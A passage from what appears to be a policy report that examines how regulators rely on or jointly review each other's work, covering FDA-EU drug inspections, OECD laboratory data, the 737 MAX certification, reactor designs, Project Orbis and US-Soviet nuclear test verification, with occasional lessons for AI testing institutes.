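The FDA and the EU countries disagreed even on the definition of "good manufacturing practice". The FDA defined it as a set of legal requirements, while the EU countries defined it as part of quality assurance and included the way a manufacturer receives its specifications from the company that holds the licence. In June 1999 they agreed to keep both definitions, in separate paragraphs.

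Problems like these could explain a delay of a year or two. To explain the longer delay, Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, look at what the agencies had to gain or lose. Trade officials led the negotiations and pushed hard for a deal, but the FDA had to carry out the part on drugs. If Americans died from a contaminated drug, and only French inspectors had seen the factory, Congress would summon the head of the FDA and probably not the trade negotiators. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that the FDA obstructed the agreement where it believed its mission was at risk. So did the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handled electrical safety. The consumer group Public Citizen sent the FDA its own objections after a public meeting in December 1999.

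The other parts of the agreement make a useful comparison because the same two governments signed them all together. Telecommunications companies pressed for their part because they wanted easier access to foreign markets. From 1998 the American regulator let private laboratories certify new equipment, which it had previously done itself. Nobody in the United States pressed for the part on electrical safety. American manufacturers could already sell in the EU without an outside test, and the laboratories that OSHA had approved didn't want European competitors. For medical devices, the two sides began with less risky products such as bandages and made any expansion depend on a pilot programme.

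Even with a good relationship between Washington and Brussels, the regulator itself therefore had to want the agreement, or someone at home had to push for it.

The Europeans, in turn, weren't sure that American regulators could vouch for US testing laboratories, because the United States had no coordinated system for checking that the laboratories were competent. NIST, which now houses the US AI institute, responded by creating a programme to oversee them.

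### What had changed by 2017

By the second attempt, the FDA needed the help. In 2009 GAO put the FDA's oversight of the global drug supply on its list of high-risk areas. By March 2021, according to GAO, 73 per cent of the factories making active ingredients for the American market and 52 per cent of those making finished drugs were overseas. Yet Pink Sheet's *FDA Mutual Reliance With EU On Inspections Is Slow Going* reported that for years the FDA continued to do over 40 per cent of its inspections in Europe, while admitting that it needed to spend the money elsewhere.

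Bollyky and Kesselheim (2020) find that drug regulators have successfully relied on foreign counterparts either as part of a trade initiative or when they could not do their own job without foreign help. The FDA had treated the 1998 agreement largely as a way to help trade. Now it could use European reports to free its own inspectors for riskier factories elsewhere.

American law was another obstacle. An inspection report can reveal how a company makes its product, and the FDA generally needed the company's written consent before sharing trade secrets with a foreign government. In 2012 Congress let the FDA share them without consent if it certifies that the foreign government has the legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect the information, and gets that government's written promise to protect it.

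The FDA also began assessing whether European regulators were "capable" rather than "equivalent" to it. A capable authority has the legal power to inspect, handles conflicts of interest properly, employs trained inspectors, has enough resources, and can act against a factory that makes bad drugs. Its procedures don't have to be identical to the FDA's. The EU kept the word "equivalent" for its own assessment of the FDA, so the amended text published by the European Union gives each side its own definition. The negotiators had avoided the argument over good manufacturing practice in the same way.

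### How a capability assessment works

In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to watch its internal audits of national regulators. The FDA then assessed each country's authority in the following way:

1. EU auditors examine the authority against 78 indicators based on those of PIC/S, the inspectors' scheme described earlier. They also watch its inspectors at work in a drug factory. FDA staff observe the whole audit.
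2. The FDA does its own assessment. It reads the country's laws on manufacturing, its conflict-of-interest policies, samples of its inspection reports, its training records and its procedures. It also checks whether the authority has a proper list of factories and a plan for inspecting them.
3. If the FDA finds the authority capable, it sets a date from which it will use the authority's reports. The date depends partly on when the authority finished correcting any problems.
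4. The FDA continues to check that the authority meets its requirements.

American observers attended 12 of the audits between 2014 and 2016, five of them in Eastern Europe, PharmTech reported. The FDA had many more authorities to assess than in 1998, because ten countries, most of them formerly communist, had joined the EU in 2004. A British-led team assessed the FDA, the only authority the EU had to review, according to *MRA*, a trade article on the first approvals, and the EU accepted the FDA in mid-2017.

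The FDA began with eight countries and added the rest as it finished assessing them. The European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) gives the dates for all but the United Kingdom, which JD Supra lists among the first eight.

| When the FDA accepted them | Countries | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 8 |
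| March to November 2018 | Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania | 20 |
| February to July 2019 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | 28 |

Accepting countries one at a time meant that a weak or late authority didn't hold up the others. Under the original plan, the FDA would have made its final judgements on all of them at the end of the transition. According to RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact*, the agreement could still lapse if the FDA had not assessed all 28 member states by 15 July 2019, although an extension was possible. The FDA accepted Slovakia, the last of them, on 11 July. From that day, importers in the EU no longer had to retest human medicines made and tested in the United States, as long as each batch came with the right certificate.

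All 28 authorities passed, with four days to spare, and the deadline may well have made the FDA more lenient. But the FDA moved more slowly on veterinary medicines, accepting 16 countries in May 2023 and taking another three years to finish the rest. If it had only wanted to complete the paperwork, it would probably have finished sooner.

### What the FDA gained

Although both governments call this mutual recognition, it is mostly reliance in the sense used here. The FDA reads the European report but decides for itself what to do about the factory. It can still inspect any factory in the EU at any time, though it expects to do so rarely. When an American and a European inspector reach different conclusions about a factory, their agencies discuss why. Each inspector saw it only on a particular day, so they may both be right.

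According to Abdoo's *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019), the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU by December 2019 after reading European reports, or about 75 a year. European regulators had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for them. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the FDA carried out 1,065 inspections at home and abroad in the 2023 fiscal year, 36 per cent fewer than in 2019. That implies around 1,660 inspections in 2019, so the annual deferrals were equal to about 5 per cent of the FDA's inspections. This share is small, but the FDA had accepted all 28 EU countries for only the last five months of the period.

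The agreement became more valuable when the pandemic kept inspectors at home. After the FDA paused most inspections in March 2020, it carried out only three abroad in the rest of that fiscal year, HSToday reported. The FDA told GAO that only its own visits and the reports of European regulators could satisfy its legal duty to inspect, according to RAPS. The European regulators had qualified through years of assessment. The FDA could use reports from other members of PIC/S, the inspectors' scheme, to watch for problems, but it would still have to inspect those factories itself later.

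Nobody has shown how much the agreement improves the quality of drugs. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed arrangements of this kind at the FDA's request and found surprisingly little data on what they had achieved, even though some were many years old. Lutter and Zorn similarly complained that the FDA published its agreements with foreign regulators but no meaningful information on its progress in carrying them out.

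The two sides have widened the agreement gradually. Since October 2025, European regulators have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in third countries such as India. The agreement still excludes human vaccines and products made from blood plasma. Britain left the EU but kept the benefit through its own agreement with the United States, which took effect in January 2021. Switzerland also has an agreement with the United States.

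### Many countries and one set of laboratory data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a multilateral system for chemical safety tests. Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, it usually has to show regulators how toxic it is. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's test data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and its principles of good laboratory practice. Each government still draws its own conclusions from the data, so one country can ban a pesticide that another allows based on the same study.

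The principles cover record-keeping, staff, equipment and the storage of samples, so that an inspector can reconstruct what the laboratory did. The United States had introduced similar rules in the 1970s, after inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large testing company, had faked results in safety studies.

Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country and audits some of their studies. About once a decade, inspectors from other countries visit to evaluate that government's monitoring. A regulator with good reason to doubt a study can ask the government of the country where the laboratory is based to investigate.

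The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies a net €309 million a year, mostly by avoiding repeated tests. It also spares many laboratory animals. The OECD runs the system, so its estimate is not independent, but repeating a two-year feeding study in every country would clearly be expensive.

Countries outside the OECD can join if they accept the same monitoring, and Brazil, India and South Africa have done so. Israel and the EU had a bilateral agreement on laboratory practice from 2000, ten years before Israel joined the OECD. They based it on the OECD's principles, so they didn't have to write their own.

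This is a much larger group than the FDA and its European partners, and its members give up more, since they can't refuse valid data just because it is foreign. They can accept this rule because a toxicity study is easy to define. A laboratory gives a known dose to a known kind of animal for a fixed period, and everyone has agreed on the method. An inspector in a drug factory has to use more judgement, and the reviewer of a new aircraft has to use even more.

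### What foreign regulators accepted about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first approved in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

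MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. It also reset after the pilots corrected it and could push the nose down repeatedly. FAA (2021) lists these two problems first among the safety issues the agency reviewed before letting the aircraft return to service. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development, increasing the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

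The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. EASA and other foreign regulators then validated it, reviewing selected points themselves and accepting the American review of everything else. Foreign regulators tend to select whatever is new or unusual about a design. Boeing had presented MCAS as an extension of a system on older 737s, so the regulators had little reason to select it.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for what to do if the stabiliser on the tail moved on its own, and foreign regulators generally followed its lead and let the aircraft keep flying. That December an internal FAA analysis, which became public a year later, estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about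 six minutes after take-off. Investigators suspected that in both accidents MCAS had responded to one faulty sensor, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

### Who stopped relying on the FAA first

Regulators normally wait for the country that approved a design to decide whether it is safe to fly, but most did not wait for the FAA to ground the MAX. China grounded it the day after the Ethiopian crash, and most other large aviation markets followed over the next two days. On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, after its experts compared satellite data from the two crashed flights, and the FAA grounded it a few hours later.

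| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Allowed it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | February 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

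The countries that grounded the 737 MAX first were generally the last to let it fly again. China's long delay may have had as much to do with its trade dispute with the United States as with safety. But Singapore and Australia, which had no such dispute, were also slow to lift their bans.

### What the joint review found

The FAA then invited other regulators to examine its work. The panel's experts came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities: those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bellamy (2019). Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the panel. Its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), came out on 11 October.

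The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, partly because the agency had only "limited involvement" in that work (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA had put too few specialists on the new design. Boeing had not told regulators enough about the system (Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). One of the panel's 12 recommendations was to pay more attention to how pilots cope with automation (PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX*, 2019).

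Boeing's own staff had done much of the certification work. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of them, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the company as in effect auditing its own design.

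Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that without delegation the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Another reason to delegate is that manufacturers know their aircraft best. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but made it illegal for managers to interfere with employees doing the delegated work.

Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA were therefore also relying on Boeing, probably more than they realised. Suppose a careful review misses one serious flaw in ten. If two regulators review an aircraft independently, they will both miss only one flaw in a hundred. If the second accepts the first one's report instead, they will still miss one in ten, however many other countries accept the same report. Real reviews are never fully independent, because every regulator reads documents that the manufacturer wrote. But a second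 regulator that asks its own questions has some chance of noticing what the first one missed.

### The second look

In the spring of 2019, EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and not delegate any of that work. It also reviewed other parts of the flight controls, and pilots from EASA and Canada flew the modified aircraft. The FAA set up a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesign and answered the joint panel's recommendations one by one.

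The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, and Brazil accepted the American decision within a week. EASA cleared it on 27 January 2021 and added its own conditions. It let pilots disconnect a stall warning that was sounding by mistake, so that they could concentrate on flying, and temporarily banned the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches. Canada also let pilots silence the false warning. These differences from the American conditions were fairly small, which suggests that the FAA's second review was much better than its first. EASA's decision came 70 days after the FAA's, about the same gap as for the Airbus in the previous section, where the FAA did the checking. The regulators had become more suspicious, but they had not gone back to repeating all of each other's work.

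### Why good credentials were not enough

Foreign regulators should probably have looked harder at the FAA, but even a general assessment as thorough as the FAA's assessment of Slovakia might well have missed the problem. The FAA had the laws, the engineers and one of the best reputations in the world. It failed because it put too few engineers on one part of one aircraft. An assessment can show that a regulator is able to do good work, but someone still has to check whether it did so in a particular case.

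The drug regulators partly close this gap by exchanging the actual inspection reports. An FDA expert who thinks a report lacks detail can call the inspector who wrote it. For the parts of the MAX they hadn't selected for review, foreign regulators mostly had a statement from the FAA that the design met the rules.

Independence from the manufacturer matters too, though the chemicals system does not require it. The company that wants to sell a pesticide usually pays for the safety tests and often runs them in its own laboratory, just as AI developers run many of the tests on their own models. Other governments accept the data because public inspectors can enter the laboratory and compare the report with the original records, and because those inspectors can expect other countries to check their work. Boeing's employees could do certification work safely only if the FAA understood that work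 well enough to challenge it, and with MCAS it did not.

All of these arrangements let a government re-examine what its partner has approved. The 1998 drug agreement had a clause allowing this, and every country that grounded the MAX was free to do so months earlier. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call the power to withdraw recognition entirely the "nuclear option", and governments are slow to use it against a partner they trust. That delay matters less for factories, because inspectors return every few years and eventually correct a bad inspection. A regulator approves an aircraft design once, without the same repeated checks, and by March 2019 airlines were flying nearly 400 of the new Boeings.

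For an approval like that, the second check has to happen before the product is in use, and the manufacturer shouldn't be able to predict what it will cover. Foreign regulators could examine a few apparently routine systems at random, as well as those the manufacturer describes as new. If they had picked one routine system in ten on the MAX, they would still have had a 90 per cent chance of missing MCAS, but Boeing would not have known which systems they would pick.

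## Does reviewing together remove duplicate work? Reactor designs and cancer drugs

Foreign regulators relied on the FAA's review of the 737 MAX partly because repeating it would have taken too long. Joint review, in which regulators share the work but decide separately, is another way to save time. Nuclear regulators have tried this with reactor designs since 2006, and medicines regulators with cancer drugs since 2019. Joint review has probably brought some cancer drugs to smaller countries months earlier, but mostly because companies now apply there sooner. Regulators still do much of the same work as before.

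### Why reactor licensing stayed national

An airline can sell an aircraft it no longer trusts, but a nuclear plant stays where it is, and people nearby may live with contamination for decades after a serious accident. In the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994), governments reaffirmed that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the country that has jurisdiction over the plant.

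Much of a licensing review also concerns the site. Two reactors of the same design may face different earthquake and flood risks and have different numbers of people living nearby. A British regulator therefore can't learn from a French approval whether the same design would be safe in Somerset.

The design is easier to share. In *Multinational Design Approval Program for New Nuclear Power Plants* (2005), Nils Diaz, then chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed three stages for doing so. Foreign regulators would first help the NRC with its own design reviews. The participating countries would then agree on engineering codes and quality rules. Finally, they would all accept fully approved designs, although each would still decide on the site, the environmental effects and the construction.

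The other NRC commissioners agreed to the first stage that September. Diaz expected it to need the equivalent of two extra full-time staff in the first year and to save work after that.

### What the design evaluation programme produced

The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), which regulators set up in 2006, was less ambitious. It began with ten regulators, including those of the United States, China and Russia, and had 16 by 2017. They compared their reviews of particular designs and tried to bring their requirements closer together, but none had to accept a design because another had approved it.

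By the end of 2021, MDEP had published 39 common positions and 43 technical reports, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report*. The NEA, which is part of the OECD, provides MDEP's staff. A common position sets out something regulators agree on, such as how to manage hydrogen after an accident. When they couldn't agree, they sometimes wrote a technical report explaining why.

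Some of this work did remove duplication. The first reactor of a new design goes through tests that may not need repeating at every later plant, and MDEP's members agreed on how later plants could use the results. They also sent observers to Taishan in China to watch engineers measure vibration inside a new EPR, a large reactor developed in France and Germany. One regulator could inspect a manufacturer of reactor parts under its own rules while others took part and used whatever results applied under theirs.

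Cooperation also gave regulators more influence over manufacturers. In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators issued a joint statement because all three had found similar problems with the EPR's control systems (ASN, *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, 2009). They wanted the safety systems to be independent enough of the ordinary controls that one fault could not disable both. Because all three regulators shared this concern, the manufacturer, Areva, could not easily dismiss it as one regulator being too strict.

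Even so, China, Finland, France and Britain each published their own safety evaluation of the EPR. In MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021), the regulators explained why they hadn't been able to share more:

- Their projects were at different stages. Finland had been building its EPR since 2005, while Britain didn't finish assessing the design until 2012.
- Their rules differed, so some common positions stayed general and others were impossible.
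- Their specialists had little time. The NEA found that the biggest obstacle to taking part in MDEP was "other regulatory work of higher priority".
- Every member country treated some of the information as confidential. The group had to invite the manufacturer and the licence applicants to its discussions, and needed their approval to use some of the details.

Regulators also left when their own projects ended. Canada withdrew from the EPR group in 2012 after finishing its review, the United States in 2016 after suspending its review, and Sweden in 2019 after its EPR project ended.

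Engineering codes were hard to reconcile too. At a 2017 MDEP conference in London, participants pointed out that the provisions of a code depend on one another, so a country can't easily replace one provision with a foreign equivalent. Companies have also invested heavily in their current practices. Most participants wanted to reduce the differences between national codes and better understand those that remained, but they didn't want a single code for the world.

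MDEP still exists, but its membership has changed. By March 2026 it had six member regulators, a Turkish chair and a Russian vice-chair, according to NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*. None of its working groups included an American, British or French regulator.

### One small reactor and three regulators

The NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) meanwhile signed a memorandum on 15 August 2019 to cooperate on small and advanced reactors. In the text CNSC published, they said their cooperation "may expand to facilitate a joint technical review", and that either side should give 180 days' notice before leaving. Their first joint report came two years later, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators complete first licensing cooperation* (2021). It covered the manufacturing codes that one company, X-energy, wanted to use for its reactor vessel in both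 countries.

They have gone furthest with the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Hitachi. In April 2022, Ontario Power Generation and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which both planned to build it, announced that they would work together. The two regulators set out their own arrangements that September in NRC and CNSC's *Charter* (2022). In practice, the cooperation works like this:

1. The power companies and GE Hitachi propose topics for joint review.
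2. The regulators write a work plan for each topic and form a team of specialists from both agencies.
3. GE Hitachi gives both regulators the same technical paper and points out where the two countries' rules differ.
4. The team reviews the paper and writes a joint report.
5. Each regulator uses the report in its own licensing review.

One topic was GE Hitachi's plan to make the reactor building and the containment vessel (the sealed structure around the reactor) from steel plates with concrete between them. The company submitted a paper on the method in October 2022, and the NRC and CNSC published their *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite (SC) Containment Vessel (SCCV)* in June 2023.

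According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Canadian regulator used this report, and another on GE Hitachi's general approach to safety, when it reviewed Ontario Power Generation's application. It found the proposals generally consistent with Canadian rules but identified areas that needed more work. GE Hitachi then wrote a more detailed report on the walls, which the two regulators also reviewed jointly. In the United States, a power company can cite such a report in its licence application once the NRC has approved it.

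Joint work on these papers did not lead to licences at the same time. Ontario Power Generation applied for a construction licence in October 2022 and received it in April 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied for its American permit in May 2025, so the two licensing reviews did not overlap. The NRC was still reviewing that application on 1 May 2026, according to its *Collaborative Projects*. By then Ontario Power Generation had applied for a licence to operate its reactor.

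Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) joined the BWRX-300 work in 2024. The three regulators now jointly review the reactor's safety strategy, control systems and stability. ONR also separately assessed the design and finished the first two steps of that assessment in December 2025. Completing them doesn't give anyone permission to build the reactor. ONR's *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 Assessment Report Civil Engineering* concentrates on the reactor building, partly because its steel-plate walls were still fairly new to Britain.

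It is hard to tell how much time all this has saved. In their work plan for the walls, *CNSC/NRC Cooperation in Pre-application Review Activities*, the NRC and CNSC stated that sharing "would not affect the schedule" of their licensing reviews. They may have wanted to reassure the applicants that cooperation would cause no delay, but they didn't promise faster reviews. A joint report on another small reactor, Westinghouse's eVinci, took 20 months.

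The manufacturer may gain more than the regulators. If three countries ask for the same changes, GE Hitachi can build nearly the same reactor in each and spread the design cost. The regulators' charter sets a more ambitious goal of joint safety reviews or acceptance of each other's technical conclusions, but they have not yet reached it for a whole reactor.

### The promise of two-year reviews

In September 2025, Britain and the United States agreed that their regulators would aim to review a reactor design within two years and license a site within one, according to ONR's *Nuclear regulators renew transatlantic agreement* (2025). Each regulator would lead on particular parts of a review. If a design had already passed checks in one country, the other country's regulator could use that work in its own assessment. The two governments expected this to cut licensing time from three or four years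 to about two, according to World Nuclear News' *Raft of US-UK nuclear deals ahead of Trump visit*.

These plans go further than joint reports on selected topics, but they are still a form of reliance, because each country would make its own assessment. They are also too recent to have produced much evidence by late 2026. TerraPower, an American company, formally submitted its Natrium reactor for British review on 16 June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Two steps forward for U.K. advanced nuclear* (2026). Natrium should be a good test, because the NRC had been reviewing it for a site in Wyoming since 2024. If ONR takes two years, it will finish in mid-2028.

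Even a quick result would be hard to interpret, because the NRC was also carrying out reforms under new executive orders and a law meant to streamline its work. Its reviews might have become faster without any help from Britain.

The IAEA began a multilateral effort in 2022, the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative. Participating regulators have worked on ways to share information, review a design together before anyone applies for a licence, and use another regulator's completed review. Separately from the regulators, companies work to make their designs and engineering requirements more alike. As in MDEP, each country still issues its own licences.

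### How Project Orbis works

Drug companies usually apply first in the United States, where they can earn the most. Patients in Australia or Switzerland may therefore wait for a new cancer drug even if their own regulator works quickly. In 2019 the FDA started Project Orbis to get companies to apply in several countries at about the same time.

That September, the American, Australian and Canadian regulators approved the same two-drug combination for advanced womb cancer on the same day. Britain, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and Israel have since joined Project Orbis. Japan followed on 10 September 2026, according to *Project Orbis*, a summary by IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves the drug industry.

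A company has to ask for its drug to take part in Project Orbis, and sends the FDA a plan of where and when it will apply for approval. The drug should be an important advance that would generally qualify for a faster review anyway, according to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*. With the company's permission, the regulators exchange their reviews and discuss the application in joint meetings, and then each makes its own decision.

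How much work the regulators can share depends on when the company applies. If it applies elsewhere within about 30 days of its American application, the regulators can review the drug together and may decide at about the same time. If it applies later, they can still work together, but the FDA usually decides first. The FDA has also sent partners its finished reviews of drugs it had already approved, which is reliance rather than joint review.

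By mid-2025, Orbis had covered 633 applications for 79 cancer drugs, according to IntuitionLabs. Between 2019 and 2023, about a third of American cancer drug approvals (81 of 244) went through it.

### Earlier applications and faster reviews

The Swiss regulator compared drugs in Orbis with other cancer drugs and reported separately on the two ways a decision can come sooner. The table gives median times, as reported by IntuitionLabs.

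| Switzerland | In Orbis | Outside Orbis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From American application to Swiss application | 33 days | 168 days | 135 days |
| Swiss review | 236 days | 314 days | 78 days |

Adding medians gives only a rough total, but it suggests that the Swiss decision came about 213 days sooner. Almost two-thirds of that time was saved before the Swiss review began, because companies applied earlier. Pink Sheet's *Project Orbis Led To 80% Cut In Submission Gap For Cancer Drugs* reported that the reduction was larger than expected.

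In other countries, too, most of the gain came before the review began. The wait between the American application and the local one fell by about 395 days in Australia and 165 in Canada, according to IntuitionLabs. An Australian official said that Orbis had "exceeded our expectations" in encouraging companies to apply earlier, but that staff and review processes remained a challenge (Pink Sheet's *Australian Regulator On The Highs & Lows Of Project Orbis*). Australia had by then finished reviewing 33 applications, 11 for new drugs and 22 for new uses of existing ones.

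The reviews themselves did not always get faster, and some regulators took longer over Orbis drugs than over others. One possible reason is that a regulator that starts at the same time as the FDA has no finished American review to read, so the arrangement may not save it any work. It would have less to do if it waited, but its patients would get the drug later.

The Swiss comparison probably also overstates how much Orbis speeds up approval. Orbis is mostly for drugs that are important advances, which regulators tend to review faster anyway. A fairer comparison would match each Orbis drug with an equally promising one outside the program. Even if Orbis does speed up approval, patients benefit only if someone pays for the drug, and settling that can take many more months.

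Another group of regulators, now called the Access Consortium, divides the work more directly. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed it in 2007, and Britain joined in 2021. When a company applies to several of them at once, one regulator can examine how the company makes the drug, another the animal studies and another the trials in patients. They check each other's reports, and each country decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

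Suppose each of the three parts takes three months of staff time. Three regulators working alone would spend 27 months in total. If each examined one part and spent a month checking each of the other two, they would spend 15 months in total. They would save nothing if they distrusted each other's work enough to repeat it.

### What made joint review save time

The EPR, the BWRX-300 and Project Orbis differ in four ways that help to explain their results.

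| | EPR | BWRX-300 | Project Orbis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | Design varied between countries | Companies wanted one standard design | Yes |
| Same file | Separate national applications | Same papers on selected topics | Mostly, in the common ICH format |
| Same time | No | For some early papers, not for licences | Yes, if the company applied promptly |
| Consent to share | Needed for some details | Agreed for the joint topics | Given when the company took part |

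Timing seems to matter most, because it can undo the advantages of the other three. Canada and the United States had the same reactor, some identical papers and a willing manufacturer, but the second power company applied for a licence only after the first had received one. The later regulator would then save more work by relying on the earlier one's finished review than by reviewing together.

AI institutes could meet the first three conditions more easily than nuclear regulators. A developer can give several institutes access to the same model and documents on the same day, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the British and American institutes in 2024. Unlike a reactor, an AI model also doesn't need design changes for local earthquake risk.

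Consent to joint review is harder to get from AI developers than from drug companies. A drug company that lets regulators share its file can start selling in several countries sooner, but a developer gets no such reward for voluntarily letting a second institute test its model, because it can usually release the model without either institute's approval. It might still agree to avoid answering two sets of questions, or because both governments asked. If large markets made independent testing a condition of sale, as supporters of a multilateral system propose, developers would have a much stronger reason to want a single shared test.

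### Whether the largest regulator does the work

Critics could object that joint review is really reliance, because the largest regulator does the work and the others copy it. This was partly true at the start of the nuclear programme. *Multinational Design Approval Program (MDAP), Stage 1* (Diaz, 2005) described the foreign regulators in the first stage as expert consultants, similar to the NRC's own contractors. Orbis also depends heavily on the FDA, which coordinates the reviews and has far more cancer specialists than most of its partners.

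However, the partners don't simply follow the FDA. In one year, several did not keep up with the American pace of approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *Taking A Look Back, And Forward, With US FDA's Project Orbis*. A regulator that only copied the FDA's conclusions should have been able to keep up. A slow regulator may have been short of staff rather than careful, but the delay suggests that it did some work of its own.

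The largest regulator doesn't always go first. Canada licensed the BWRX-300 before the much larger US NRC had received an application for it. The Access Consortium operates without the FDA or the European Union.

A small regulator may still do a better job in a joint review than alone. If Singapore has only a few specialists in a rare cancer, they can read the FDA's questions and spend their time on what the FDA left out. But they may gradually stop looking for such gaps, and then a mistake by the FDA would spread to every partner, as the FAA's mistake did with the 737 MAX. Partners can reduce this risk by writing down their main concerns before they read the lead regulator's conclusions.

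It isn't obvious who would lead a joint review of AI models. The American government has more influence over the developers, while the British institute has far more money for testing.

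## Can rivals check each other? Nuclear verification and the US–China AI dialogue

Regulators who reviewed reactors and cancer drugs together could mostly trust their partners to be honest. The United States and the Soviet Union each had to assume the other would cheat if it could. They still measured each other's nuclear explosions, and Argentina and Brazil, whose rivalry was milder, have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but so far they have announced no way to check each other's claims.

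### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not take effect for 16 years, largely because the Americans weren't sure they could tell whether the Soviets were obeying it.

They had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismometers thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists used a formula of roughly this form, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield (the energy released) in kilotons, and *a* depends on the rock:

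*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The value of *a* was about 0.35 higher at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than in Nevada, because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves. An analyst who used the Nevada value for a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three. A legal 150-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 440 kilotons. American officials knew about the difference but disagreed about how large it was. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists disagreed.

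Measuring a few Soviet explosions at close range would settle the argument. Under the 1974 treaty, the two countries would exchange data on past tests only after ratification, and the United States didn't want to ratify until it could measure the tests better. Private scientists reached the Kazakh site before government ones did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the site to study how well the rock carried waves.

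The two governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August with Soviet scientists present, and the Soviets set one off in Kazakhstan on 14 September with American scientists present. Each side measured both explosions by two methods.

For the first method, they lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface measured how quickly it shortened, which happens faster in a bigger explosion. The Americans preferred this method and claimed it was accurate to within about 30 per cent. For the second, each side recorded the explosion at its own distant seismic stations. The Soviets preferred this method because it kept foreigners away from their test site.

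The visitors could then compare their cable reading, the host's reading and the seismic estimates. Each government also gave the other the yields of five earlier explosions, which helped their seismologists correct the formula to account for the local rock.

In the first instant of an explosion, the cable can also pick up signals that reveal how the bomb works. A new protocol to the treaty, which the two presidents signed in June 1990, therefore let the host block those signals. It also gave each side the right to use the cable method on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it took effect on 11 December 1990.

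The experiment solved the technical part of the dispute, but only after the politics had changed. Gorbachev and Reagan had agreed in December 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and a Soviet leader who still saw inspectors as spies would not have let them near a bomb. The solution also came late, since the Soviet Union carried out its last test seven weeks before the testing treaty took effect and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

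### Neighbours with secret plants

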